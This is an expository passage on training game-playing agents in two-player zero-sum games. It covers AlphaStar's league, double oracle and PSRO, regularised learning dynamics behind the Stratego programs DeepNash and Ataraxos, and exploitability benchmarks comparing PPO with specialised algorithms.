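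In the full run, the league grew to almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues computed an equilibrium over all the players at each stage and found that most of its weight was on recent ones, which suggests little cycling or forgetting. The main agents also improved steadily against 17 scripted styles of play that were not part of the league.

Among the Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. They counted a cycle only if each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. If a third of the players were main agents, there would be 26 times as many possible trios with an exploiter as without one, which is too few to explain the roughly 15,000-fold difference in cycles.

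Against people on the official online system, the imitation policy ranked above 84% of players and the final agents ranked above 99.8%. The agents played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not test whether someone who faced AlphaStar repeatedly could learn to exploit it.

### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

AlphaStar's shares and thresholds were engineering choices. An older method, double oracle, grows a pool in a way that guarantees an equilibrium at the end. Each player starts with a small set of policies, and then:

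1. The trainer fills a table with the expected payoff of every policy in one player's set against every policy in the other's.
2. It computes an equilibrium of the game in which players may choose only from these sets.
3. Each player finds a best response, from all possible policies, to the opponent's equilibrium mixture and adds it to its set.
4. If neither best response gains anything, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it returns to the first step.

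If neither player can gain by switching to any other policy, the mixtures are by definition an equilibrium of the full game. The gains in step 3 also give the exploitability of the current mixtures without extra computation. The algorithm needs three rounds in rock, paper, scissors when it starts from rock.

| Round | Pool | Equilibrium over the pool | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
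| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | No gain possible | 0 |

Lanctot and colleagues adapted this to large games as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO uses deep reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response and fills in the payoff table by simulating games. The opponent's mixture stays fixed while the new policy trains, so non-stationarity arises only between rounds, as in alternating training.

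PSRO can also use mixtures other than the equilibrium, and several familiar methods are special cases. Putting all the weight on the opponent policy that is still learning gives simultaneous training, while weighting all the finished policies equally gives fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a best response to an equilibrium mixture may play badly in situations that the mixture never reaches, so they give every policy in the pool a minimum probability.

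The method requires a lot of computation. When each player has 100 policies, adding one more to each side creates 201 new pairings, which take 201,000 games to evaluate at 1,000 games each. Each new policy may also have to relearn the basics. Lanctot and colleagues therefore proposed a faster version that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel, each against slightly outdated copies of the others, but each policy's opponents again change while it trains. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to reduce the computation by removing the game simulations. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) is another recent variant.

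### How many rounds it can take

Double oracle always terminates in a finite game, because each round adds at least one new deterministic policy and there are finitely many to add. But there can be an enormous number of them, and *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves that the algorithm sometimes has to add a constant fraction of them, even in a game with a simple solution.

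In their main example, both players secretly pick a number below $2^k$ by choosing its $k$ binary digits one at a time. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. At equilibrium, both players choose the highest number. But if $M is the highest number in the pool, no best response is above $M+1$, because a larger number would still beat the whole pool but would not earn the extra point against $M$. The pool's maximum therefore rises by at most one per round. With 20 digits, the game lasts only 20 moves but there are 1,048,576 numbers, and from random starting policies the algorithm needs at least about 350,000 rounds on average. Accepting an approximate equilibrium does not reduce the number of rounds much.

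This game has no cycles, since a higher number always beats a lower one. Double oracle is slow here because the payoffs reward the smallest possible improvement.

The proof for this game does not depend on how the algorithm breaks ties, but the players must act without seeing each other's earlier digits. Zhang and Sandholm's exponential bounds for tree-form games, such as poker, assume that the algorithm always breaks ties in the worst way. Two variants, sequence-form and extensive-form double oracle, are guaranteed to finish such games in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the tree. Zhang and Sandholm report that, in practice, plain double oracle usually reaches strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games.

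### Skill and cycles

Whether a trainer needs a pool at all may depend on how much of the game is plain skill. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that the payoffs of any symmetric zero-sum game split into two parts:

$$J(\pi,\mu)=\underbrace{s(\pi)-s(\mu)}_{\text{skill}}+\underbrace{c(\pi,\mu)}_{\text{cycles}}.$$

The strength $s(\pi)$ is the policy's average payoff against all policies. The cyclic part $c$ is the remainder. It averages to zero for every policy, so each gain against one opponent comes with a loss against another.

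Suppose A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 0.5, and C beats A by 0.2. Averaging each policy's margins over all three policies, including itself, gives strengths of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. On strength alone, A would beat C by 0.2. The remainder is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.4. The cyclic part is larger than the differences in strength here, so a learner that only tries to beat its current opponent will keep cycling among the three policies.

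Self-play works well on the skill part but makes no overall progress on the cyclic part. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this in Colonel Blotto, a highly cyclic game in which players divide coins among several areas and try to win the most. The final self-play agent did worse than the pools produced by three versions of PSRO. But a pool of every agent that self-play had produced slightly outperformed two of the three. Part of PSRO's advantage therefore came from having a varied pool to choose from at the end, rather than from training against a pool.

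However, the split depends on the population as well as the rules, because the averages are taken over the policies in it. If the example contained three copies of C, the strengths would be −0.02 for A, 0.2 for B and −0.06 for C, and B would look strongest.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proposes that games people enjoy share a structure shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the variety of strategies at that skill level that beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the top and bottom because there are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone, and wide in the middle because there are many ways to be mediocre.

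"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that cycles among strategies of intermediate skill can be extremely long. Two Go players could use their first stones to signal which strategy each is following, then use a prearranged table to decide who resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, and Go allows a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. No sensible learner would play these strategies, so the proof gives little evidence about the cycles that arise in training.

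The link to pool size comes from a simplified model in which strategies lie in layers and every strategy beats all those in lower layers. Suppose the pool contains a whole layer, and the trainer adds only strategies that beat every member of the pool. Any new strategy must then come from a higher layer, because one from a lower layer would lose, and those in the same layer are already in the pool and cannot beat themselves. The pool has to be as large as the widest layer the learner still has to cross, so a learner that starts near the top, thanks to human data or a search algorithm, needs a smaller pool.

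Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on simplified versions of real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board, built mostly from about 1,000 search-based players of varying strength. They started with a pool of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the pool on average. Training with small pools cycled, but above a critical pool size, which differed between games, it reached the strongest players in almost every experiment. The critical size was one for a game of pure skill, while no pool was large enough for a purely cyclic game.

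These results support the idea, but the simulated learner always chose the weakest player that satisfied the condition. Czarnecki and colleagues designed it this way to offset their samples' bias towards strong players. Real reinforcement learning may gain more skill at each step and need a smaller pool.

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) repeated the test with data from real chess games. It found much cyclic play among players rated 1300 to 1700, in the middle of the range, as the theory predicts. But the smallest pool that worked was not always the same size as the largest group of strategies in a cycle.

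AlphaStar's main agents formed few cycles, which is also consistent with a narrow top, but they had trained to beat the whole league, and that might explain the lack of cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to find a game's greatest width without searching its entire tree. Anyone training agents for a large game therefore has to find a sufficient pool size by experiment.

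## Stratego: regularising the policy so that the latest version settles

A trainer can also stop the cycling without storing past opponents, by adding a term to the training objective that penalises each player for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty damps the oscillations in the players' policies, so the latest policy itself can settle. Two programs for the board game Stratego, DeepNash (2022) and Ataraxos (2025), depend on this method. The penalty also shifts the point at which the players settle, so both programs need a way to remove that error.

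### Damping the circle

In matching pennies, suppose that each player pays a penalty of $k/2$ times the squared distance between its probability of heads and ½. The equations for the two leanings become

$$\frac{du}{dt}=4v-ku,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-4u-kv.$$

The players circle at a constant distance from the equilibrium if there is no pull. Adding the pull shrinks this distance in proportion to $e^{-kt}$, so in continuous time any pull makes them converge.

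Finite steps make this harder, because each simultaneous step also carries the players slightly outwards. One step of size $h$ multiplies the squared distance by

$$(1-hk)^2+16h^2,$$

which is below 1 only if

$$h<\frac{2k}{k^2+16}.$$

For a weak pull, the limit is about $k/8$. The players approach the equilibrium fastest at half the limit, where each step multiplies the squared distance by $16/(k^2+16)$.

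| Strength of the pull, $k$ | Step size must be below | Fastest step size | Steps to cut the distance tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.059 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.0062 | about 7,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.00125 | 0.00062 | about 737,000 |

Weak regularisation therefore needs small steps. It is slow both because the steps are shorter and because a smaller share of each step moves the players inwards. With the step size of 0.05 used in the earlier comparison of update rules, a pull of $k=1$ brings the players from a distance of 0.1 to 0.003 in 118 steps, closer than optimistic updates do. A pull of $k=0.1$ is too weak for that step size, and the squared distance still grows by 3% per step.

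### The price of a fixed reference

The pull does no harm in matching pennies because the reference, an even mix, happens to be the equilibrium. Suppose instead that the first player also pays the second $0.5v$, which rewards the second player for showing heads. The equilibrium moves to (0.5, 0), where the first player shows heads 75% of the time and the second half the time. With a pull towards (0, 0), the players come to rest where

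$$4v=ku,\qquad 4(0.5-u)=kv.$$

For $k=1$, that point is about (0.47, 0.12). Its exploitability is 0.044, and further training does not reduce it. With $k=0.1$, the players settle at about (0.4997, 0.012), where the exploitability is 0.003, but they take roughly a hundred times as many steps. The error is roughly proportional to $k$, and the number of steps is roughly proportional to $1/k^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many steps.

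One remedy is to weaken the pull during training and shrink the steps along with it. In this game, the pull must fall no faster than about $1/\sqrt t$, or the steps and the pull together become too weak to remove the players' initial error.

The other remedy keeps the pull strong and moves the reference. Once the players have settled near (0.47, 0.12), that point becomes the new reference and training continues. Each stage multiplies the distance between the reference and the equilibrium by $k/\sqrt{k^2+16}$, which is 0.24 for $k=1$. Three stages of 150 steps each, 450 in total, reduce the distance from 0.5 to 0.12, then 0.03, then 0.007. With a fixed reference, the players would settle equally close only if the pull were about 0.057, and they would then need more than 22,000 steps to cover 90% of the way to that point.

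### R-NaD: a reference that moves in stages

DeepNash uses the second remedy, in a form called regularised Nash dynamics, or R-NaD. The theory comes from Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*. They first extend the recurrence result of Mertikopoulos and colleagues from one-round games to sequential games with hidden information, such as poker, so the cycling is not peculiar to toy examples. They then change the reward. If the learner plays action $a$ from policy $\pi$ and the opponent plays $b$ from policy $\mu$, the learner receives

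$$r(a,b)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\alpha\log\frac{\mu(b)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

The learner loses reward when it takes an action that is more probable under its policy than under its reference policy, and gains reward when the action is less probable. With $\alpha=0.2$ and a reference that gives heads and tails equal probability, a player that shows heads 90% of the time loses 0.2 × ln 1.8, or 0.12, whenever it shows heads, and gains 0.32 whenever it shows tails. On average, the player loses $\alpha$ times the KL divergence of its policy from the reference. The opponent's reward changes by the opposite amount, so the game remains zero-sum.

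Within a stage, the players learn by replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. Perolat and colleagues prove that the players settle by tracking the KL divergence from the altered game's equilibrium to the current policies, summed over both players. In an unaltered game with an interior equilibrium, the corresponding sum stays constant and the players cycle. In the altered game, the ordinary payoffs never increase the sum, and the new terms reduce it at a rate of at least $\alpha$ times its current size, so it shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$.

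In a game with many moves, the guaranteed rate is slower. It is $\alpha$ times a factor that depends on how likely the opponent and chance are to let each situation arise, because a player learns little about situations it rarely meets. In a game that lasts hundreds of moves, this factor is tiny, so the theorem gives almost no information about how long training will take. Another way of altering the reward removes the factor by dividing the penalty by that probability, but the resulting reward is harder to estimate from sampled games.

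At the end of each stage, the settled policies become the next references. Perolat and colleagues prove for one-round games that this brings the players closer to the true equilibrium every time, by at least the KL divergence between the new policies and the old. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method on matching pennies, with $\alpha=0.2$ and both players starting from a reference policy that plays heads 99.9% of the time. The first stage in the table below comes from that paper, and the later ones come from solving the same equations again.

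| After stage | First player's probability of heads | Second player's probability of heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.263 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.386 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.02 |

A larger $\alpha$ makes each stage faster and more stable but keeps its result closer to the old reference, so training needs more stages.

The 2020 proof that the stages converge in sequential games applies only when every equilibrium is interior, meaning it gives every action a positive probability. The paper conjectures that the result holds more generally. The proof surely doesn't cover Stratego, because no good player would place the flag, whose capture loses the game, unprotected in the front row.

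### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board. The players then take turns moving a piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both are revealed and the weaker one leaves the board. A few pieces have special powers. The spy, for example, can capture the marshal, the strongest piece, but only by attacking first. A player wins by capturing the flag or by leaving the opponent without a legal move. Each player has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, so the methods that solved poker by considering every hidden hand are infeasible in Stratego.

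Counterfactual regret minimisation with neural networks, used in poker, would again require an average policy. Training against past versions, as in StarCraft, can work, but Perolat and colleagues (2022) argue that it lacks theoretical foundations and is hard to tune for a new game. R-NaD needs only the current policy and one reference policy.

DeepNash keeps $\alpha$ at 0.2 throughout. One network learns both to arrange the pieces and to move them by playing itself. Each stage lasts a fixed number of learning steps, 10,000 at first and 100,000 later, whether or not the policy has fully settled. At the end of each stage, a moving average of the network's weights becomes the new reference. To avoid a sudden change, DeepNash shifts gradually from the old reward to the new one over the first half of the next stage.

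The trained policy still made occasional blunders. The network gives every legal move some probability, and the KL penalty discourages it from pushing any probability to zero. A 0.1% chance of a blunder hardly matters on one move, but over 500 moves it adds up to a 39% chance of at least one. Opponents could exploit this by making harmless moves and waiting. Perolat and colleagues therefore removed every move with a probability below 3% and rounded the remaining probabilities, both in a final phase of training and in play. They also added hand-written rules for play against people, including one that rejected moves that a two-step lookahead showed to be obvious mistakes. The lookahead rule affected fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns.

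DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. On Gravon, an online games site, it won 42 of 50 ranked games against people in April 2022 and ranked third both for that year and of all time. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to discount the ranking. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and the site's final 2022 list has only 25 names. DeepNash's opponents also did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly.

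### Magnetic mirror descent

Ataraxos builds on a simpler rule called magnetic mirror descent, which puts the pull into the policy update instead of the reward. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum…*, choose each new policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q_t(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\frac1h\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t),$$

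where $q_t(a)$ is the expected value of action $a$ against the current opponent and $\pi_t$ is the previous policy. The second term pulls the policy towards the reference, which they call the magnet. The third limits the size of the update, much as the KL version of PPO does.

With two actions, the solution is easy to state in terms of log-odds. If $\ell$ is the logarithm of the first action's probability divided by the second's, then

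$$\ell_{t+1}=\frac{\ell_t+\alpha h\,\ell_{\text{ref}}+h\,(q_t(1)-q_t(2))}{1+\alpha h}.$$

The new log-odds are a weighted average of the current policy's and the reference's, plus a shift towards the better action. For example, a player might show heads 80% of the time, with a reference that shows each side equally often, $\alpha=0.2$ and $h=1$. The update lowers the probability of heads to 76% if heads and tails currently earn the same, and to 69% if heads earns 0.4 less than tails.

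Once the policies stop changing, each action's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{q(a)/\alpha}$. If the reference policy is uniform, this is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players make large mistakes less often than small ones but never stop making either. With $\alpha=0.1$, an action worth 0.1 less than another is still about 37% as likely.

Sokota and colleagues (2022) prove that the policies approach this point exponentially fast if

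$$h\le\frac{\alpha}{L^2},$$

where $L$ measures how strongly a change in one player's policy can change the other's incentives. Each step then multiplies the remaining divergence by at most $1/(1+h\alpha)$. This is the general form of the condition in matching pennies. There, with squared distances in place of KL divergences, $L$ is 4 and the limit is $k/16$, half the largest step that works for a weak pull under the simpler rule.

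The theorem covers one-round games, and sequential games if the players represent their policies as probabilities of whole sequences of moves. Deep reinforcement learning instead applies the update separately in each situation. Sokota and colleagues tested that version on four small games, including Leduc hold'em. It converged in all four, but they could not prove that it always does.

They also tried both remedies for the bias: weakening the pull and the step size together, and letting the reference trail behind the current policy. Both versions approached a Nash equilibrium and performed about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation or better, but an improved form of that algorithm performed best. Neither remedy has a general convergence proof for this update rule. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses magnetic mirror descent in a system that learns a model of the game, reports that no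 convergence result is known for switching the reference or for weakening the pull.

For larger games, they turned an existing implementation of PPO into magnetic mirror descent by changing its KL penalty. In two board games with hidden moves, 3×3 Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, they trained a new opponent for 10 million steps against each finished policy. Their agent lost the least to these opponents, while plain PPO did not reliably become harder to exploit with more training. They tuned their method's pull and step size but ran PPO with default settings, so the comparison is weak evidence of what well-tuned PPO can do.

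### Ataraxos

Ataraxos, the Stratego program of Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, uses the first remedy. The reference stays fixed, while the pull towards it weakens and the updates get smaller as the program improves. Ataraxos trains on games between the current policies, or versions only slightly older, and uses no opponent pool or average policy.

One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. The setup network determines which starting positions the move network trains on, and the move network's results determine which arrangements appear strong. When the researchers replaced the learned arrangements with random ones to test how much this dependence mattered, the program's rating rose much less during training. Random arrangements are weak, and training on them also gave the move network a wrong model of where a good opponent hides its pieces.

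For the move network, the objective in iteration $n$ is PPO's clipped term minus two penalties:

$$0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{old}})+\alpha_n\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \alpha_n=\frac{0.05}{n^{0.3}}.$$

Ataraxos's reference picks a movable piece at random and then picks one of that piece's legal moves at random, so having more legal moves doesn't make a piece more likely to be picked. Suppose a player has ten movable pieces. Nine have one legal move each, and the tenth is a scout, which can cross the board in one turn and has nine legal moves. The reference selects the scout 10% of the time, whereas an even choice among all moves would select it half the time.

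The setup network receives an entropy bonus, with a weight of $0.1/n^{0.3}$, for making the arrangement of all 40 pieces as a whole hard to predict. This matters because an opponent who can guess the arrangement has a large advantage.

### Weakening the pull and the updates together

The first KL penalty corresponds to a step size of $h=10$ in magnetic mirror descent, which is far larger than the theorem for one-round games allows. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the theorem requires $h$ to be no larger than $\alpha$, which here starts at 0.05. In practice, the network takes small gradient steps instead of jumping to the maximum of its objective, so much of the limit on the updates comes from the learning rate. PPO's clipping and a cap on the size of the gradient limit them further. Sokota and colleagues found that these mechanisms complemented each other.

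The move network's learning rate follows its own schedule, $0.5/n^{1.1}$, limited to between 0.000005 and 0.0001. Training lasted about 42,000 iterations.

| Iteration | Pull towards the reference, $\alpha_n$ | Learning rate of the move network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0032 | 0.00002 |
| 42,000 | 0.0021 | 0.000005 |

Between iterations 1,000 and 42,000, the pull falls to a third of its strength while the learning rate falls to a twentieth. In matching pennies, a pull one third as strong needs steps about one third as long, so this schedule shortens the steps more than the damping condition alone would suggest. Learning from sampled games adds noise, which is another reason to take smaller steps late in training. Sokota and colleagues report that the schedule was crucial for fast early learning and for avoiding a plateau later.

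The researchers compare regularisation to an energy reserve. If they weakened it too slowly, the program remained underdeveloped. If they weakened it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its entropy collapsed, and afterwards it could learn little and was often easy to exploit. A policy that almost never plays an action produces almost no games that could show the action has become useful. This is a serious handicap against a changing opponent, because the best action now may be one that the policy stopped playing long ago.

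For Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of the game, the same researchers kept the learning rate for moves constant and stopped weakening the pull once its strength reached 0.006, which happens after about 560 iterations under their formula. The method therefore does not require a falling learning rate, and the right schedule appears to depend on the game.

Ataraxos also trains only on those of its moves whose estimated advantage is in the largest quarter by absolute size and is at least 0.01. This filter made each iteration about 2.5 times faster. More surprisingly, the program also learned more from each game and reached a higher final level. Without the filter, its play became much more random. The researchers do not have a full explanation. One possibility is that the regularising pull is the main influence on the policy in positions where every move is about equally good, so leaving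 those positions out weakens the regularisation overall.

To test for cycling and forgetting, 22 checkpoints from the training run played each other, with at least 2,000 games per pairing. Later checkpoints generally beat earlier ones, as expected with damped training. The training itself included no games against past versions. AlphaStar had needed such games to keep beating its own past versions.

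### One more regularised update before each move

During a game, Ataraxos improves its policy for the current position before it moves. A third network, trained on the finished program's games against itself, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this network and plays out 1,000 short continuations, each 40 moves long, using the move network for both sides. Averaging the predicted results gives an estimated value $\hat q$ for every legal move. Ataraxos then draws its move from the policy that maximises

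$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\hat q(a)]-0.002\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-0.02\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{network}}).$$

This is one more step of magnetic mirror descent. The pull towards the reference is about as strong as at the end of training, but the penalty for moving away from the network's policy is only a fifth of the corresponding penalty in training, which allows a larger step. A larger step is safer here because it changes the policy in only one position, and because 1,000 continuations give a better estimate than training gets for any single move.

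If the network and the reference give two moves equal probability, a move whose estimated value is 0.02 higher becomes about 2.5 times as likely as the other. A blunder whose estimated value is 0.2 lower than a good move's becomes roughly 9,000 times less likely than the good move. The search can therefore suppress the kind of rare mistake that DeepNash needed a 3% cutoff to remove.

The researchers varied the settings of the search and measured the effect on Elo ratings.

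| Version | Elo rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Full search | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| 200 continuations instead of 1,000 | 2189 | 2164–2216 |
| Continuations of 10 moves instead of 40 | 2189 | 2165–2215 |
| No pull towards the reference | 2174 | 2138–2215 |
| No pull towards the network's policy | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

The full search gains 123 points, which corresponds to scoring about 67% against the network alone. Without the pull towards the network's policy, the program is 362 points weaker than with no search. It then plays close to a best response to its own simulated opponent, and Sokota and colleagues explain that this exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents do not share. The pull towards the reference also seems to help, but the intervals with and without it overlap.

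These ratings come from games against a fixed opponent. The researchers warn that Elo is an imperfect measure for Stratego, partly because the randomness in good play narrows the margins between players.

### The match against Pim Niemeijer

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, drew four and lost one. At the world championship the following month, it won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

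Training the setup and move networks took one week on 16 H100 GPUs and 163 million games. The network that guesses hidden pieces took four more days on four GPUs. Sokota and colleagues put the total computing cost of Ataraxos at under $8,000. They estimate that DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at current prices, about 500 times as much, based partly on a DeepNash researcher's memory of how long training took.

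It is unclear how much of this saving comes from the regularisation, because Ataraxos also had newer hardware, a different kind of network and a simulator that ran about 10 million moves per second on a single GPU. DeepNash trained for 7.21 million steps on 768 games each. If it used each game once, that is about 5.5 billion games, 34 times as many as Ataraxos needed. DeepMind told the researchers that DeepNash's code no longer works, so the two programs cannot play each other.

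The match gave Niemeijer a reasonable chance to find a weakness in Ataraxos. The games were spread over three weeks, he knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a $1,000 fee. If Ataraxos had a flaw that a leading player could find and exploit repeatedly within 20 games, it would probably have lost more than once. If the games were independent, an evenly matched program would have had a 0.026% chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games.

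However, a high score against one person puts no upper limit on how exploitable Ataraxos is. The paper does not estimate its exploitability, and training an adversary against the full program would take a lot of compute. Ataraxos takes about 1.26 seconds per move, and the games against Niemeijer lasted 612 moves on average, half of them Ataraxos's own. A million games of that length would take about 12 years on one H100. Researchers could first train an adversary against the move network alone, which takes only about 0.004 seconds per move, and then test whether the adversary's strategy still works against the full program.

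## Benchmark games: comparing the methods by exploitability

Nobody has measured how exploitable DeepNash and Ataraxos are. In smaller games, researchers can calculate exploitability exactly, so they can train agents with each method and compare them directly. Rudolph and colleagues ran the largest such comparison so far and found that none of the specialised methods they tested beat well-tuned PPO. Two papers from 2026 tried to improve on PPO by changing the policy it is pulled towards.

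### Why head-to-head results mislead

In a game with cycles, winning a match does not show which player is harder to exploit. Suppose one rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, while a second player always chooses paper. The second player wins their match by an average of 0.25 points per round. But a best-responding opponent can win 1 point per round against the second player and only 0.25 against the first. An equilibrium player would draw with both on average, so a tournament would not show that it is the only one of the three that cannot be exploited.

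Head-to-head results also make tuning harder, because a change that helps against one opponent can hurt against another. Rudolph and colleagues add that researchers have never agreed on a common set of opponents, so results can't be compared across papers.

### Calculating exploitability exactly

A researcher can estimate the score between two fixed policies by averaging the results of a few thousand games. Exploitability is harder to estimate because it requires finding the best possible opponent. That opponent must choose an action in every information state, which is everything a player has seen and done so far. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where neither player sees the other's moves, there are about 3,300 game states for every information state. The best move depends on how likely each possible game state is, which depends on how the tested policy plays in all the earlier states.

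Most earlier papers therefore reported exact exploitability only for very small games such as Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues consider such games a poor test. Success in Leduc means learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations, whereas a large game requires an agent to play well in situations it has never seen.

Their program handles games with millions of information states in four steps:

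1. It turns each policy into a list with one entry for every sequence of a player's own observations and actions. The entry is the product of the probabilities of those actions. If $x$ and $y$ are the two players' lists, the first player's expected score is $x^\top A y$, where the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs, weighted by chance.
2. It calculates $Ay$, which gives the payoff of each of the first player's sequences against the second player's policy.
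3. It works backwards from the last moves. In each information state, it picks the action with the highest total and passes that total back to the previous decision. The result is the best response and its score.
4. It does the same for the second player and combines the two scores into the exploitability.

These lists are about 1,000 times smaller than the full game tree, and the program recalculates parts of $A$ as needed instead of storing it. On a 24-core machine, it finds a best response in each of five large games in 11 to 47 seconds. OpenSpiel's routine ran out of memory on all five, even with 256 GB.

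| Game | Information states | First player's expected score at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

In Liar's Dice, the players roll in secret and take turns making higher claims about all the dice on the table, until one challenges the other. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and the dark version hides the opponent's pieces. A player that chooses an occupied cell chooses again under the ordinary rules but loses its turn under the abrupt rules. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1 in all five games, so an exploitability of 0.2 means a best-responding opponent wins 60% of its games if there are no draws.

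Dark Hex is a special case because the first player can always win without randomising. The second player's policy therefore has no effect on exploitability, which depends only on whether the first player has found a winning strategy.

For larger games, researchers fix the finished policy and train a new agent to beat it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained such agents with reinforcement learning and search, and their estimates converged to the exact values in small games. In a large game, the estimate is only a lower bound, because a better agent might win more. If the new agent wins 0.2 points per game, the true exploitability is at least 0.2.

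### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. Four were designed for games with hidden information: neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), policy-space response oracles (PSRO), R-NaD, and ESCHER, a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation. The other three were general policy-gradient methods: PPO; phasic policy gradient (PPG), a PPO variant that trains the critic partly in separate phases; and magnetic mirror descent, which they built by adding a KL penalty to PPO.

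They first tried 50 settings for each algorithm in each game, with three random seeds per setting. They created the settings by randomly multiplying or dividing most of the default values in published code by up to eight. They then reran the five best settings for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds. The new seeds matter because the best of 50 settings probably scored well partly by luck. The two rounds consisted of 5,250 and 1,750 runs of 10 million steps each, and together used over 345,000 CPU hours.

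None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the three general ones in any game. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually had higher exploitability, and ESCHER's was much higher in every game. The table shows PPO's average score per game against three of the other algorithms, with each side moving first in half the games.

| Game | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
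|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent finished within 0.03 of one another in every game. Here the head-to-head results broadly agree with exploitability.

In the four board games, half of the PSRO settings ended with an exploitability of about 0.99 or more, so a best response beat them almost every time. PSRO did find an equilibrium in some Dark Hex runs, perhaps because that game has a winning strategy that needs no randomness. Results got worse when Rudolph and colleagues let each best response train for up to 160,000 games instead of 8,000, presumably because fewer rounds then fit into 10 million steps.

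Exact calculations on the same games help explain these results. Even with exact best responses and averages, ordinary fictitious play had an exploitability of 0.19 in Abrupt Dark Hex and 0.29 in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe after 512 iterations. NFSP approximates this process, so some of its weakness probably comes from fictitious play itself. A version of counterfactual regret minimisation reached 0.001 or less in both games, so ESCHER's problem must lie in learning from sampled games with neural networks. Rudolph and colleagues point out that ESCHER collects data with a policy that moves at random, so its data may rarely include the positions that matter.

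### Why PPO may be enough

PPO's success is surprising because simple self-play can cycle, and many earlier papers had included PPO only as a weak baseline. Rudolph and colleagues explain that PPO already contains the main parts of magnetic mirror descent, since its entropy bonus pulls the policy towards a reference and its clipping limits each update. A tuned PPO agent is therefore already regularised, much like the matching pennies players whose strategies settle instead of cycling when they are pulled towards a reference.

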